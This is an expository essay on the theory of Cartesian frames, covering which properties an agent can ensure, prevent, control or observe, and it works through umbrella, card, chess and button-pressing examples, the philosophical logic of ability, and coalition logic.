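# Ensurables and preventables: what an agent can guarantee in a Cartesian frame

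## What it means to guarantee something: an umbrella and the weather

In the theory of Cartesian frames, a property of the world is *ensurable* for an agent if the agent has some option that makes the property true no matter what everything else does. It is *preventable* if the agent has some option that makes it false no matter what everything else does, and *controllable* if it is both ensurable and preventable. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe artificial intelligence), introduced these definitions in October 2020, in the first of a series of twelve posts. The series draws on category theory, but these definitions need only sets and a table.

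### Why ask what an agent can force

In the standard formal picture of an agent, which Garrabrant calls the cybernetic agent model, the environment sends the agent an observation, the agent sends back an action, and the cycle repeats. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical idealisation of a perfectly general learner, works this way. Garrabrant (2020), in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, objects that such models take the agent, the environment and the channels between them as given, and that they commit to one way of dividing the world into variables. A real agent is part of the world it acts on, and nobody has labelled its channels. To apply the cybernetic model to a person speaking, for example, we must first decide whether the output is the movement of the mouth or the words.

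Garrabrant avoids the question by dropping outputs as a basic notion and listing the facts about the world that the agent can force to be true or false. The list includes the movement of the mouth, the words, and anything that is certain to follow from the words. The theory still assumes that the agent chooses freely among options, and that options correspond to ways the world can go. Inputs, outputs and even time must then be derived. The slides for Garrabrant's talk *Cartesian Frames* (2020) list the theory's "conceptual parents" as Hutter's model, game theory, and Judea Pearl's work on causality, in which causal diagrams are derived from statistical data without causal labels.

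The theory does not cover what the agent wants or what it will do. In *Cartesian Frames*, a presentation for philosophers, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) say that decision theory is about which act in a given set is best, while their subject is the set itself.

### The frame and its matrix

A Cartesian frame C = (A, E, ·) over a set W of possible worlds consists of two sets, A and E, and a rule, written ·, that takes an element a of A and an element e of E and returns a world a·e in W. The elements of A are the agent's options, the ways it can choose to be. Garrabrant avoids calling them "actions" because an option may be a whole policy covering a year. The elements of E are the possible environments, the ways everything outside the agent can be. A world is a complete outcome at the chosen level of detail.

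In Garrabrant's first example, an agent chooses to carry an umbrella (u) or not (n) without knowing whether there will be rain (r) or sun (s). The agent's options are A = {u, n}, and the possible environments are E = {r, s}. Worlds differ only in the umbrella and the weather, so W = {ur, us, nr, ns}. The frame is a matrix with options as rows and environments as columns.

| | r (rain) | s (sun) |
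|---|---|---|
| u (umbrella) | ur | us |
| n (no umbrella) | nr | ns |

It looks like the payoff table of a two-player game, except that the cells hold worlds where a game would have utilities.

A property of the world is a subset S of W, namely the worlds in which some statement is true. "The agent has an umbrella" is {ur, us}, and "it is raining" is {ur, nr}. The definitions are then:

Ensure(C) = {S ⊆ W : there is an a in A such that, for all e in E, a·e ∈ S}

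Prevent(C) = {S ⊆ W : there is an a in A such that, for all e in E, a·e ∉ S}

Ctrl(C) = Ensure(C) ∩ Prevent(C)

One can check these conditions by eye on the matrix. S is ensurable if some row lies wholly inside S, preventable if some row lies wholly outside it, and controllable if there is a row of each kind. Garrabrant and colleagues connect their framework to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition that the agent has the power to make true if he pleases. Taken literally, this definition picks out the ensurable properties rather than the rows.

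The umbrella frame has two rows, {ur, us} and {nr, ns}, and W has sixteen subsets. To find the ensurable ones, start with each row and add worlds to it in every possible way. That gives seven sets:

The agent can ensure seven sets of worlds: the two rows, {ur, us} and {nr, ns}; the four sets that add one world to a row, {us, nr, ns}, {ur, nr, ns}, {ur, us, ns} and {ur, us, nr}; and W.

To find the preventable ones, start with each row again and take worlds away. A set that lies inside one row misses the other row entirely, so the option belonging to that other row prevents it. This also gives seven sets:

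{ur, us}, {nr, ns}, {ur}, {us}, {nr}, {ns}, {}.

Only {ur, us} and {nr, ns} appear on both lists, so these are the controllables. The agent can decide whether it has an umbrella. The set {ur}, "umbrella in the rain", is preventable by leaving the umbrella at home, but the agent cannot ensure it because the sun may shine. The set {ur, us, nr}, "there is an umbrella or there is rain", is ensurable by taking the umbrella, but the agent cannot prevent it because it may rain.

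Twelve of the sixteen subsets appear on at least one list. The remaining four are {ur, nr} (it rains), {us, ns} (the sun shines), {ur, ns} (the umbrella matches the weather) and {us, nr} (the umbrella does not match the weather). Each contains exactly one world from each row, so no row lies entirely inside or entirely outside it.

### What follows directly from the definitions

Preventing S is the same as ensuring its complement W∖S, because an option a keeps every world a·e out of S exactly when it keeps every such world in W∖S. Every fact about ensurables therefore has a corresponding fact about preventables. S is also controllable exactly when W∖S is. For example, an agent that controls whether it has an umbrella also controls whether it lacks one.

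*Ensurables are closed under supersets, and preventables are closed under subsets.* If a row lies inside S, it lies inside every superset of S. To take Garrabrant's example, if I can make sure that mammoths exist, I can make sure that mammoths or cave bears exist. Likewise, a row that lies entirely outside S lies outside every subset of S. Controllables have neither closure property. The set {ur, us} is controllable, but the agent can't prevent {ur, us, nr} and can't ensure {ur}.

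*Adding options or removing environments never shrinks any of the three families.* If a row lies inside S, it stays inside S, because adding other rows doesn't change it and deleting columns only removes entries from it. The same goes for a row outside S. For example, deleting the sun column from the umbrella frame reduces the rows to {ur} and {nr}. The agent can then ensure any property that contains at least one of these two worlds, which makes twelve properties instead of seven. It controls the eight that contain exactly one of them.

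An example that Garrabrant and colleagues devised for another purpose shows the effect of an extra row. A driver can take a seaside road, which she values at 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, or a highway, which she values at 5 in any weather. Let the worlds be the values 1, 5, 6 and 7. The driver can ensure "at least 5" by taking the highway. But both rows contain 5, so she can't prevent any set that contains 5 or ensure any set that lacks it, and therefore she controls nothing. If she then discovers a country road worth 6 in any weather, she can control "at least 6", because she can ensure it by taking the country road and prevent it by taking the highway.

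*Ensurables are not closed under intersection.* The agent can ensure that it has an umbrella and can ensure that it has none, but the intersection of {ur, us} and {nr, ns} is empty, and the agent cannot ensure the empty set because every option leads to some world. Closure can also fail when the intersection is nonempty. Taking the umbrella ensures {ur, us, nr}, and leaving it ensures {nr, ns, us}, but their intersection {us, nr} is one of the four properties on neither list. The two guarantees come from different rows, and the agent can choose only one row. If a single option ensures both S and T, it also ensures S ∩ T.

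An agent with no options can ensure nothing and prevent nothing, since both definitions require one. If the agent has an option but there is no possible environment, it can vacuously ensure and prevent every property, even the empty one. If A and E are both nonempty, W is ensurable and {} is not.

### The order of the quantifiers

Consider S = {ur, ns}, the property that the agent has an umbrella exactly when it rains. For every environment there is an option that yields S, since u gives ur in the rain and n gives ns in the sun. But u gives the outcome us in the sun, and n gives nr in the rain, neither of which is in S. No single option yields S in both environments, so S is not ensurable.

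The definition contains the phrase "there is an a such that for all e". Reversing the order to "for all e there is an a" gives a weaker condition, which every ensurable property meets and {ur, ns} meets too. The weaker condition allows the option to be chosen after seeing the column, whereas Garrabrant's requires a single option that works for every column, so the guarantee holds even if the agent doesn't know what the environment is doing. An agent that could see the weather would have another option, "umbrella if and only if it rains", and adding that row would make {ur, ns} ensurable.

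A property can therefore be outside the agent's control in two different ways. The agent can't affect whether it rains, since both options give the same answer in each column. The agent's choice does affect whether the umbrella matches the weather, since switching options changes the answer in both rain and sun. Both properties are neither ensurable nor preventable, so "not controllable" in this theory does not mean "beyond the agent's influence."

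### The same pattern in the logic of ability

Philosophers had arrived at this order of quantifiers earlier, through a puzzle about the word "can". Anthony Kenny argued in 1975 that "she can do A" cannot mean "she does A in some accessible world of the right sort". That reading is natural because modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, treats "possibly A" as "A is true in some accessible world". In Kenny's example, he can pick a card that is either red or black from a pack on request, but he cannot pick a red card on request, or a black one.

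The entry on abilities in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why the case is so damaging. Suppose that being able to draw a red or black card means that there is a suitable world where one draws a red or black card. If the card drawn in that world is red, then by the same definition one is able to draw a red card, and if it is black, one is able to draw a black card. Changing which worlds count as suitable does not help, because the step from "possibly A or B" to "possibly A, or possibly B" is valid even in the weakest standard modal logic. Kenny concluded that ability is not any kind of possibility.

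A small frame reproduces the case. Two cards lie face down, one red and one black, and the agent can take the left one, the right one or neither.

| | red on the left | red on the right |
|---|---|---|
| take left | red | black |
| take right | black | red |
| take neither | none | none |

The property {red, black} is controllable because taking either card ensures it and taking neither prevents it. The property {red} is not ensurable, and by the symmetry of the table, neither is {black}. So an agent can guarantee a disjunction without being able to guarantee either disjunct, as Kenny observed.

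Mark Brown answered Kenny along these lines. On Brown's reading, I can bring about A if some action open to me would assure A, even if it leaves many other details of the outcome unsettled. The truth condition in Brown (1988), *On the Logic of Ability*, requires A to be true at every world in some relevant cluster of worlds. If each row of a matrix is treated as a cluster, this is the definition of an ensurable property. The quantifier over clusters behaves like possibility, and the quantifier over worlds within a cluster behaves like necessity. If the agent has only one option, there is one row, and S is ensurable when it holds throughout that row, so ensurability is plain necessity. If there is only one environment, each row is a single world, and S is ensurable when it holds in at least one of them. Ensurability is then plain possibility, as when someone who sees the faces of the cards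 can pick a red one, and the inference Kenny rejected is sound.

The logic of ability also agrees with the frames on conjunction. Pacuit (2011), in the lecture slides *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, lists the step from "able to A and able to B" to "able to do both" among the principles that fail for ability. Kenny's own example, which Mandelkern (2024) quotes at length in the seminar handout *Week 1*, is that John can be a smoker and can be a non-smoker, but no possible world has him as both.

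The two differ on closure under supersets. Kenny says that the President of the United States has the power to bring it about that Moscow is destroyed, but not the power to bring it about that Moscow either is or is not destroyed. In a frame, the second property is W, which any agent with at least one option can ensure. Mandelkern finds Kenny's argument good for "can bring it about that" but doubts that it carries over to "can". Schnieder's *On what we can ensure* (2008) argues against a closely related principle, that whoever can bring about the truth of a conjunction can bring about the truth of each conjunct. Superset closure implies this principle for ensurables, because S and T are both supersets of S ∩ T. An unsigned essay, *Dynamic Modality in a Possible Worlds Framework* (2012), gives an example modelled on one of Schnieder's. Susan, a good shot, stands with a gun in front of Tim,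 the last Tasmanian tiger. She can bring about the extinction of the species, which amounts to Tim's being dead and every other Tasmanian tiger's being dead, but the deaths of the others are not her doing.

These examples count against reading "ensurable" as "within the agent's power to bring about", but not against it as an account of a guarantee, since a property that holds in every cell of the matrix holds whatever the agent picks. The notion of control handles most of them. Neither the tautology about Moscow nor the deaths of the other tigers is preventable, so neither is controllable, while the destruction of Moscow and the extinction of the species can be controlled. Control does not rule out one further case in the essay. Suppose the shortest movement of my arm that I can deliberately make runs from a to b, and c lies between them. By moving or keeping still, I control whether my arm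 travels from a to c, and the essay treats it as absurd that I should have that ability. The ability seems harmless once the property is stated exactly, which is that the arm covers the stretch from a to c, perhaps on its way further. Stopping at c is a different property, and no option ensures it.

In another respect, ensurability is stricter than everyday ability. Kenny's hopeless darts player, who hits the bull once in a lifetime, does not have the ability to hit it. Hitting it is not ensurable in a Cartesian frame either, because the lucky throw is one good cell in a row with many bad ones. But a good golfer who misses an easy putt still had the ability to sink it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Sinking it is not ensurable, though, if even one possible environment, however rare, spoils the putt.

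A frame also holds more information than Brown's clusters do. If we swap the two entries in the bottom row of the umbrella matrix, n gives ns in the first column and nr in the second. Ensurability depends only on which worlds share a row, and the rows contain the same worlds as before, so the agent can ensure, prevent and control exactly the same properties. But ur and ns now share a column, and in the other column neither option makes the umbrella match the weather. Which worlds share a column starts to matter when the agent can make its choice depend on the weather.

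## An agent that sees the weather: why nothing can be both observed and controlled

Suppose the agent can look out of the window before deciding whether to take the umbrella. It can still take the umbrella in any weather (u) or leave it in any weather (n). It also gains two options, "umbrella if and only if it rains" (u↔r) and "umbrella if and only if the sun shines" (u↔s). The possible environments and the worlds do not change.

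| | r (rain) | s (sun) |
|---|---|---|
| u | ur | us |
| n | nr | ns |
| u↔r | ur | ns |
| u↔s | nr | us |

The new rows, {ur, ns} and {nr, us}, are now ensurable. Adding worlds to them gives no other new ensurable properties, because the agent could already ensure every set of three worlds without the window. The number of ensurable properties therefore rises from seven to nine. The preventable properties are their complements, so there are also nine.

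Nine sets also meet the weaker condition, "for every environment there is an option that yields S", which only requires S to contain at least one world from each column. There are three ways to do this in each column, which gives nine sets. Two of them were not ensurable before the agent had the window. Now, whenever one option works in the rain and another works in the sun, the agent has a single option that copies the first in the rain and the second in the sun, so the order of the quantifiers no longer matters.

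The change shows up in the six properties that contain exactly two worlds:

| Property | Without the window | With the window |
|---|---|---|
| {ur, us}: umbrella | controllable | controllable |
| {nr, ns}: no umbrella | controllable | controllable |
| {ur, ns}: umbrella matches weather | neither ensurable nor preventable | controllable |
| {nr, us}: umbrella does not match | neither ensurable nor preventable | controllable |
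| {ur, nr}: rain | neither ensurable nor preventable | observable |
| {us, ns}: sun | neither ensurable nor preventable | observable |

The matrix does not determine which rows are the agent's basic choices and which are policies built out of them. We can start from u and n and build the other two rows, but Garrabrant points out that we could equally start from "match the rain" and "match the sun". Always taking the umbrella is then the complicated policy of matching the rain when it rains and the sun when it shines.

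### Observing as being able to respond

In everyday speech, someone observes the rain by seeing or hearing it. Garrabrant's definition leaves the senses out and asks whether the agent can make its behaviour depend on the rain. Given a property S and two options a0 and a1, the set if(S, a0, a1) contains the options that carry out the conditional policy "a0 if S, and a1 if not":

if(S, a0, a1) = {a ∈ A : for all e in E, a·e = a0·e if a·e ∈ S, and a·e = a1·e if a·e ∉ S}

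The property S is observable if the agent has such an option for every pair:

Obs(C) = {S ⊆ W : for all a0, a1 in A, there is an a in A with a ∈ if(S, a0, a1)}

Let S be rain, {ur, nr}. A policy that depends on the rain copies its first entry from one row and its second entry from another. Each entry has two possible values, so four rows can arise this way, and the agent at the window has all four. The agent without a window lacks the row for "u if it rains, n if not", so it can't observe the rain. It observes only {} and W, which every agent observes, since "a0 if W, otherwise a1" is just a0.

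Rohin Shah notes in his summary of the series for the *Alignment Newsletter* that even one missing conditional policy makes a property unobservable. For example, if we delete the row u↔s, the agent no longer observes the rain, although it can still carry an umbrella exactly when it rains. The definition also requires a·e and a0·e to be the same world in every detail. *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, the fifth post in the series, shows that what an agent observes therefore depends on how much detail the worlds contain.

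Having a sensation is therefore not enough for observing. Someone who leaves home without an umbrella and then feels the first drops senses the rain too late, so she does not observe it in a frame that describes her decision at the door. Observing is a closure property of the whole set of options, not an event like switching on a weather forecast. Shah compares it to the way a neural network handles its inputs. If we treat the network's parameter setting as its choice, then its outputs can depend on its inputs in any way, and in this sense the network observes its inputs.

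Most models of agents separate raw sensory data from the conclusions that the agent draws from them. Observables include both, because they are closed under "not", "or" and "and". Swapping a0 and a1 gives closure under "not". For "or", if S and T are observable, the agent can choose a2 in if(S, a0, a1) and then a3 in if(T, a0, a2). Where T holds, a3 copies a0. Where T fails, a3 copies a2, which copies a0 if S holds and a1 if it doesn't. So a3 carries out "a0 if S or T, otherwise a1". Closure under "and", which ensurables lack, follows from the other two. An agent that can observe both rain and wind can thus condition its choice on rain without wind.

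Adding options can remove an agent's observables but never its ensurables. An agent whose only option is u observes the rain trivially, since "u if it rains, u if not" is just u. If we add the option n, the agent no longer observes the rain unless it also has u↔r and u↔s. Deleting an environment never removes an observable, because the conditional policies then have to work in fewer environments.

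### The self-defeating policy

An agent's choice can't affect a property that the agent observes. If S is observable, every column of the matrix lies either entirely inside S or entirely outside it.

To prove this, suppose that a column e is mixed, with a0·e outside S and a1·e inside S. If S were observable, the agent would have an option a that copies a0 where S holds and a1 where S fails. If the world a·e is in S, then it equals a0·e, which is not in S. If a·e is not in S, then it equals a1·e, which is in S. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so S is not observable.

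The option a would have to make S false if S is true and true if S is false. Shah compares it to the sentence "this sentence is false". In the umbrella frame, this policy would be to leave the umbrella at home if you are carrying it and carry it if you aren't. This is a worse defect than the missing row in the frame without a window, which we could fix by adding u↔r to the matrix. No new row would help here, because no world could fill the cell.

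The lemma also explains why observables are not closed under supersets. The agent at the window observes the rain but does not observe "rain or umbrella", {ur, nr, us}, because the sun column contains one world in the set (us) and one outside it (ns).

Shah interprets the lemma to mean that the environment must completely control any observable property. He adds that this condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the agent has no window, each column still determines whether it rains, but the agent can't observe the rain because it has too few options for responding to it.

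Since the columns decide what an agent could observe, two agents with the same initial rows can end up observing and controlling different things. Suppose we swap the bottom row of the umbrella matrix, so that n gives ns in the first column and nr in the second. The environment is now like a prankster who runs the weather and has decided beforehand either to suit the agent's choice (the first column) or to spoil it (the second). If the agent learns which, it gains two conditional options. It can take the umbrella when the prankster will suit its choice and leave it at home otherwise, which gives ur and nr, or it can do the reverse, which gives ns and us. This agent therefore controls whether it rains and observes whether the umbrella will match the weather, while the agent at the window observes the rain and controls the match.

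### Two incompatibility theorems

Both of the main results about observables and controllables follow from the lemma about columns, as Garrabrant's slides point out.

*If E is nonempty, no property is both controllable and observable.* When S is controllable, one row lies entirely inside S and another entirely outside it. Every column crosses both rows, so it is mixed, with entries both inside and outside S. Since E is nonempty, there is at least one such column, so S is not observable.

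The proof requires at least one environment. If a frame has options but no environments, the agent vacuously controls and observes every property, so the theorem fails. Garrabrant (2020), in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, proves a slightly stronger version in which these frames are the only exceptions. That version also covers the frame with no options and no environments, where the agent controls nothing because it has no options.

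*A property S is both ensurable and observable exactly when the agent has at least one option and every world in the matrix is in S.* Suppose the agent can observe S and can ensure it by some option a. The row of a lies inside S, so every column contains at least one world in S. By the lemma, every column then lies wholly inside S, and so does the whole matrix. Conversely, if the agent has at least one option and the whole matrix lies inside S, any option ensures S, and a0 itself carries out "a0 if S, otherwise a1" because S always holds.

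So the only observable properties an agent can guarantee are the inevitable ones. The same argument, applied to the complement of S, shows that an agent can prevent an observable property only if that property holds in no cell of the matrix.

Garrabrant gives a second proof. If S is observable, the matrix splits into two smaller ones, one with the columns inside S and one with the columns outside it. The agent at the window is in effect two agents, one for rain and one for sun, which is an instance of a general way of combining frames. If some option ensures S, its row has a world from S in every column. The second matrix contains no worlds from S, so it must have no columns. Likewise, if some option prevents S, the first matrix has no columns. An agent that controls S can both ensure and prevent it, so if it could also observe S, it would have no possible environments.

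Seeing more can give an agent more control. In the umbrella frame, adding the window raises the number of observable properties from two to four, and the number of controllable properties rises by the same amount. Looking at the rain doesn't let the agent control it, but it does let the agent control how the umbrella and the weather go together. The first theorem rules out overlap between the observable and controllable properties, but it allows both families to grow together.

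### A bystander and an all-powerful agent

At the extremes, though, one family does crowd out the other. Consider first a powerless bystander, who has one option and faces four possible environments, one for each world:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only option | ur | nr | us | ns |

The single row contains every world, so the bystander can ensure only W and prevent only {}, and therefore controls nothing. But it observes all sixteen properties, because the only pair of options is its sole option paired with itself, and that option carries out "this if S, this if not" for any S.

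Now turn the matrix on its side, so that the agent has four options and there is one possible environment:

| | only environment |
|---|---|
| choose ur | ur |
| choose nr | nr |
| choose us | us |
| choose ns | ns |

This agent chooses the world directly, so it can ensure any nonempty set by choosing a world in it. It can prevent any set except W by choosing a world outside it. It therefore controls every set except {} and W, as Garrabrant's introductory post concludes. However, the post has a mistake in its preventable sets, which a reader noticed in the comments. It closes the four single-world sets under subsets, which would give only those four sets and {}. If only those were preventable, the agent would control four sets instead of fourteen.

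The all-powerful agent observes almost nothing. There is one column, it contains all four worlds, and only {} and W avoid dividing it. Here are the numbers for all four umbrella frames, out of sixteen properties:

| Agent | Ensurable | Preventable | Controllable | Observable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bystander | 1 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| no window | 7 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| window | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| all-powerful | 15 | 15 | 14 | 2 |

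An agent that can bring about any world observes nothing, and an agent that can do nothing observes everything. This sounds wrong, but Garrabrant replies that the theory is about which choices an agent has, so the nearest thing to an input is something the agent can condition its choices on. An agent with one option trivially satisfies every conditional policy, while an agent with too many options could use them to falsify whatever it was supposed to be conditioning on.

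The reply works better for the all-powerful agent than for the bystander. If the agent decides whether it rains, no one could follow the policy "make it dry if it rains, and make it rain if it's dry", so in a real sense the rain can't be an input to its decision. But nothing about the bystander would differ if it observed less, and a stone would qualify as an observer as well as a person would. "Observable" here means that no conditional policy is missing from the agent's options. An agent can meet that standard because it is well informed, or because it has too few options for any policy to be missing.

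### Moves that pass out of the agent's hands

The matrix of a Cartesian frame doesn't show what happens first. But Garrabrant reads the first theorem as a hint that what an agent can observe has to come before what it can control.

Shah gives the example of a chess game in which Alice plays White and Bob plays Black. Alice's options are complete strategies, and the worlds are complete games. Bob's first move is not observable in Alice's frame, even though she has seen it by her second move, because her own first move can't depend on it. The column lemma gives another reason. A column is a strategy for Bob, and his first move may depend on Alice's, so the column alone doesn't determine it.

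The remedy is to make Alice's first move part of the environment, which the series calls externalising. In the new frame, Alice chooses only the rest of her play, and a column fixes both her first move and Bob's answer to it. All her remaining choices can depend on that answer, so it is now observable. Externalising each of her moves in turn gives a sequence of frames in which Alice loses controllables and gains observables. By her third move, she can observe Bob's first two moves but no longer controls her own first two.

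In a smaller game, we can count the properties that Alice can ensure, control and observe. Suppose Alice moves, then Bob, then Alice again, with two options for each move. There are eight possible games and hence 256 properties. At the start, Alice can ensure S if she has a first move after which, however Bob replies, she has a last move that puts the game in S. She can ensure 207 of the properties, control 162 and observe only {} and W.

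Once her first move belongs to the environment, she can ensure S only if each of the four possible openings (her first move and Bob's reply) leaves her a last move that puts the game in S. There are 81 such properties. Of these, she controls the 16 that contain exactly one of the two games that can follow each opening. But she now also observes 16 properties, one for each set of openings.

She now has sixteen options instead of eight, because her last move can depend on a first move that she did not choose. These extra options don't make up for the loss, since the environment now chooses her first move. Garrabrant proves that as more of an agent's choices pass to the environment in this way, the agent never gains a controllable or loses an observable.

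Garrabrant also suggested representing time by the partitions of W that an agent could choose between while observing other partitions. A partition divides W into cells that don't overlap, as Alice's last move divides the eight games into two groups of four. In the comments on the post about time, a reader asked whether "could choose" a partition means that the agent can ensure every cell or that it can control every cell. The reader then saw that the two readings coincide for any partition with at least two cells, because an agent that can ensure every cell can prevent any one of them by ensuring another. The argument fails only for the partition whose single cell is W, which has no other cell to ensure. Before seeing this, the reader had worried that merging cells might spoil the agent's ability to choose under the second reading, because the union of two controllable properties need not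 be controllable.

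## Two people and a button: how guarantees combine

Alice and Bob each decide whether to press a button, and the button counts as pressed if at least one of them presses it. Rohin Shah uses this game to show how a team's powers can differ from those of its members. Let there be only two worlds, P (pressed) and N (not pressed). From Alice's point of view, Bob is part of the environment:

| | Bob presses | Bob refrains |
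|---|---|---|
| Alice presses | P | P |
| Alice refrains | P | N |

Alice can ensure {P} by pressing. Bob may press even if she doesn't, so she can't prevent {P} and therefore controls nothing. Bob's frame is the same with the names swapped.

If we treat the pair as one agent, nobody is left in the environment, which then has a single state. Three of the pair's four joint choices lead to P and one leads to N, so without duplicate rows the frame is:

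| | only environment |
|---|---|
| at least one presses | P |
| both refrain | N |

The pair can ensure {P} and can ensure {N}, so it controls whether the button is pressed. Neither person can ensure {N} alone, because each needs the other not to press the button.

### What a coalition can force

Game theorists studied guarantees by groups long before Cartesian frames. In *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory* (1982), Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg describe a voting committee by an effectivity function, which records, for each coalition T and each set B of outcomes, whether T can force the outcome into B. Marc Pauly turned this idea into a logic in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002), where the formula [C]φ means that the coalition C can guarantee an outcome where φ is true. If the coalition is Alice alone and everyone else counts as her environment,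 she is effective for a set exactly when she can ensure it.

The main rule for combining such guarantees is superadditivity. If two coalitions have no members in common, and one can force the outcome into X while the other can force it into Y, then together they can force it into X ∩ Y. This works because each coalition can carry out its own strategy, and each strategy succeeds whatever outsiders do. A single agent can't combine its guarantees this way because it picks only one row.

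Therefore, if Alice can ensure S, the other players can't prevent S even by acting together. Otherwise, everyone together could force the outcome into the empty set, which is impossible. Garrabrant states the same fact for a frame and its transpose, the matrix with agent and environment exchanged. If one row were entirely inside S and one column entirely outside it, the world in the cell where they cross would have to be both in S and not in S.

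Superadditivity gives only a lower bound on what a group can ensure. Alice and Bob can each ensure {P} and W, so the rule yields {P} and W for the pair. It misses {N}, which they can ensure together by both refraining, because the worlds are described too coarsely to show who pressed. If the worlds record this, Alice and Bob can each ensure that they themselves refrain, and the intersection of those two sets contains only the world where nobody pressed.

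Pauly gave a short list of conditions, including superadditivity, meant to describe exactly the effectivity functions that come from games. Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini, in *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*, showed that the conditions are not sufficient when there are infinitely many outcomes. Suppose a single player can force the outcome into any infinite set of whole numbers but into no finite one, and the empty coalition, which makes no choices, can force every set that leaves out only finitely many numbers. These powers satisfy the conditions, but no one-player game produces them, because each strategy in such a game leads to one number and so forces a set with one member. A Cartesian frame can give its agent the same guarantees by adding an environment. The agent has one option for each infinite set, and the environment picks the number from that set.

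Unlike a single frame, a model of coalition logic has a game for every state, and the outcomes are further states, so a formula can express that Alice can put Bob in a position to guarantee something later. Pauly also found that deciding whether a formula of the logic is satisfiable is PSPACE-complete. If agents couldn't combine their strategies, the problem would be NP-complete, which is probably easier.

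Garrabrant's framework doesn't fix the list of players in advance. Taking Alice, Bob or the pair as the agent gives three ways of dividing the same world into an agent and an environment, and the theory has maps for comparing them.

### Playing in someone else's environment

Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be frames over the same W. A morphism from C to D is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

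a·h(f) = g(a)⋆f for every a in A and f in F.

The functions run in opposite directions. When C's agent chooses a and D's environment chooses f, g translates a into an option in D, and h translates f into an environment in C. The equation requires both games to end in the same world, so C's agent can play in D's environment as if it were still playing its own game.

Each of Bob's choices gives a morphism from Alice's frame to the pair's, and so a way of fitting Alice into the pair. If h sends the pair's only environment to "Bob refrains", g can send pressing to P and refraining to N. If h sends it to "Bob presses", g must send both of Alice's options to P.

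S is ensurable in C exactly when there is a morphism from 1_S to C. Here 1_S is the frame with a single option b, in which the environments are the worlds in S and environment s leads to world s. Its agent is a bystander who has been promised that the world will be in S. The bystander who observed everything in the umbrella example is the agent of 1_W.

To prove this, suppose first that (g, h) is such a morphism, and let a = g(b). For every e in E, a·e is the world h(e), which is in S, so a ensures S. Conversely, if some option a ensures S, set g(b) = a and h(e) = a·e. Every value of h is in S because a ensures S, and the equation holds by construction.

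*If there is a morphism from C to D, everything ensurable in C is ensurable in D.* One proof composes the morphism from 1_S to C with the one from C to D. The result also follows from the matrices. Every entry g(a)⋆f in the row of g(a) equals a·h(f), which is an entry in the row of a. So if the row of a lies inside S, the row of g(a) does too. Replacing S by its complement gives the same result for preventables, and therefore for controllables. The pair can ensure {N} and Alice can't, so there is no morphism from the pair's frame to hers.

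Garrabrant reads a morphism from C to D as showing that D's agent is at least as strong as C's. Some agents can't be compared this way. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* describes a student who has decided not to cheat on a test and doesn't know how demanding her teacher is. Her frame has a morphism to the one she had yesterday, when cheating was still an option, and another to the one she would have if she knew the teacher was demanding. Neither of these two stronger frames has a morphism to the other.

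Having more ensurables is not enough for a morphism, either. Swapping the two entries in the bottom row of the umbrella matrix leaves the ensurables unchanged, but there is no morphism from the original frame to the swapped one. To reproduce the umbrella row, h must match the first column with rain and the second with sun. The other row must then be nr followed by ns, but the swapped frame has only ns followed by nr. A morphism must use the same h for every option, whereas we can compare ensurables one at a time. Garrabrant knew of no efficient general way to tell whether a morphism exists and conjectured that the problem might be NP-complete.

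### Putting the pair back together

Alice's and Bob's frames don't determine the frame of the pair. As Shah points out, the environment in each frame can press the button, and neither frame rules out a third person, Charlie, who might press it too.

Garrabrant's construction for combining agents, the tensor, makes the ambiguity explicit. *Cartesian Frames Definitions* defines the team's options as pairs, with one option for each member. An environment for the team is a pair of functions. One assigns Bob an environment for each of Alice's options, and the other assigns Alice an environment for each of Bob's. For every pair of options, the two members' frames must give the same world. Such a pair of functions is a morphism from Alice's frame to the transpose of Bob's.

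Suppose Alice presses the button and Bob refrains. Alice's frame gives P, so Bob's must too, which means that Bob's environment has to be "someone else presses". The same holds with the names exchanged. If both refrain, their frames agree when someone else presses in both environments or in neither. The tensor therefore has two environments. In one, whether the button is pressed depends only on Alice and Bob. In the other, Charlie presses it whatever they do, so the pair can't ensure {N}.

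The definitions let us delete environments from the tensor as long as each member's original frame can still be recovered, up to duplicate rows and columns. We can delete the environment where Charlie presses, but not the other one, because without it Alice's choice would never matter. That leaves two candidate frames for the pair, one with full control of the button and one without. If the worlds record who pressed, the frames can agree in only one way, so the pair's frame is unique.

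### Who chooses the game

A team's members act together. Two other operations, the sum and the product, combine frames as alternatives and differ in who chooses between them. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* illustrates them with a mining robot, a drilling robot and an AI supervisor that can take over either one. In the sum, the supervisor decides which robot to take over and then chooses that robot's action. In the product, something in the supervisor's environment, such as its human operator, decides which robot the supervisor takes over.

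The options of the sum C ⊕ D are the options of C together with those of D. Its environments are pairs (e, f), because the environment needs a reply ready for either game. The product C & D reverses this. Its options are pairs (a, b), a plan for each game, and its environments are those of C together with those of D.

A set S is ensurable in the product of two frames exactly when it is ensurable in both. The row of (a, b) is the row of a followed by the row of b, so it lies inside S exactly when both of those rows do.

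*The ensurables of a sum are the sets that are ensurable in at least one of the frames, unless exactly one frame is null.* The null frame has no options and no environments. In the sum C ⊕ D, the row of an option a from C repeats each entry a·e once for every environment f of D. If D has an environment, the row contains the same worlds as before, so a ensures the same sets, and likewise for the options of D. If D has an option but no environments, it ensures every set vacuously, and so does the sum. If D is null, adding it to C brings in no options but removes every column, because there are no pairs (e, f) left. For example, if C has one option and one possible world w, it can ensure only the sets that contain w, but C ⊕ null ensures every set, including the empty one. Garrabrant recommends not thinking of null as a real frame.

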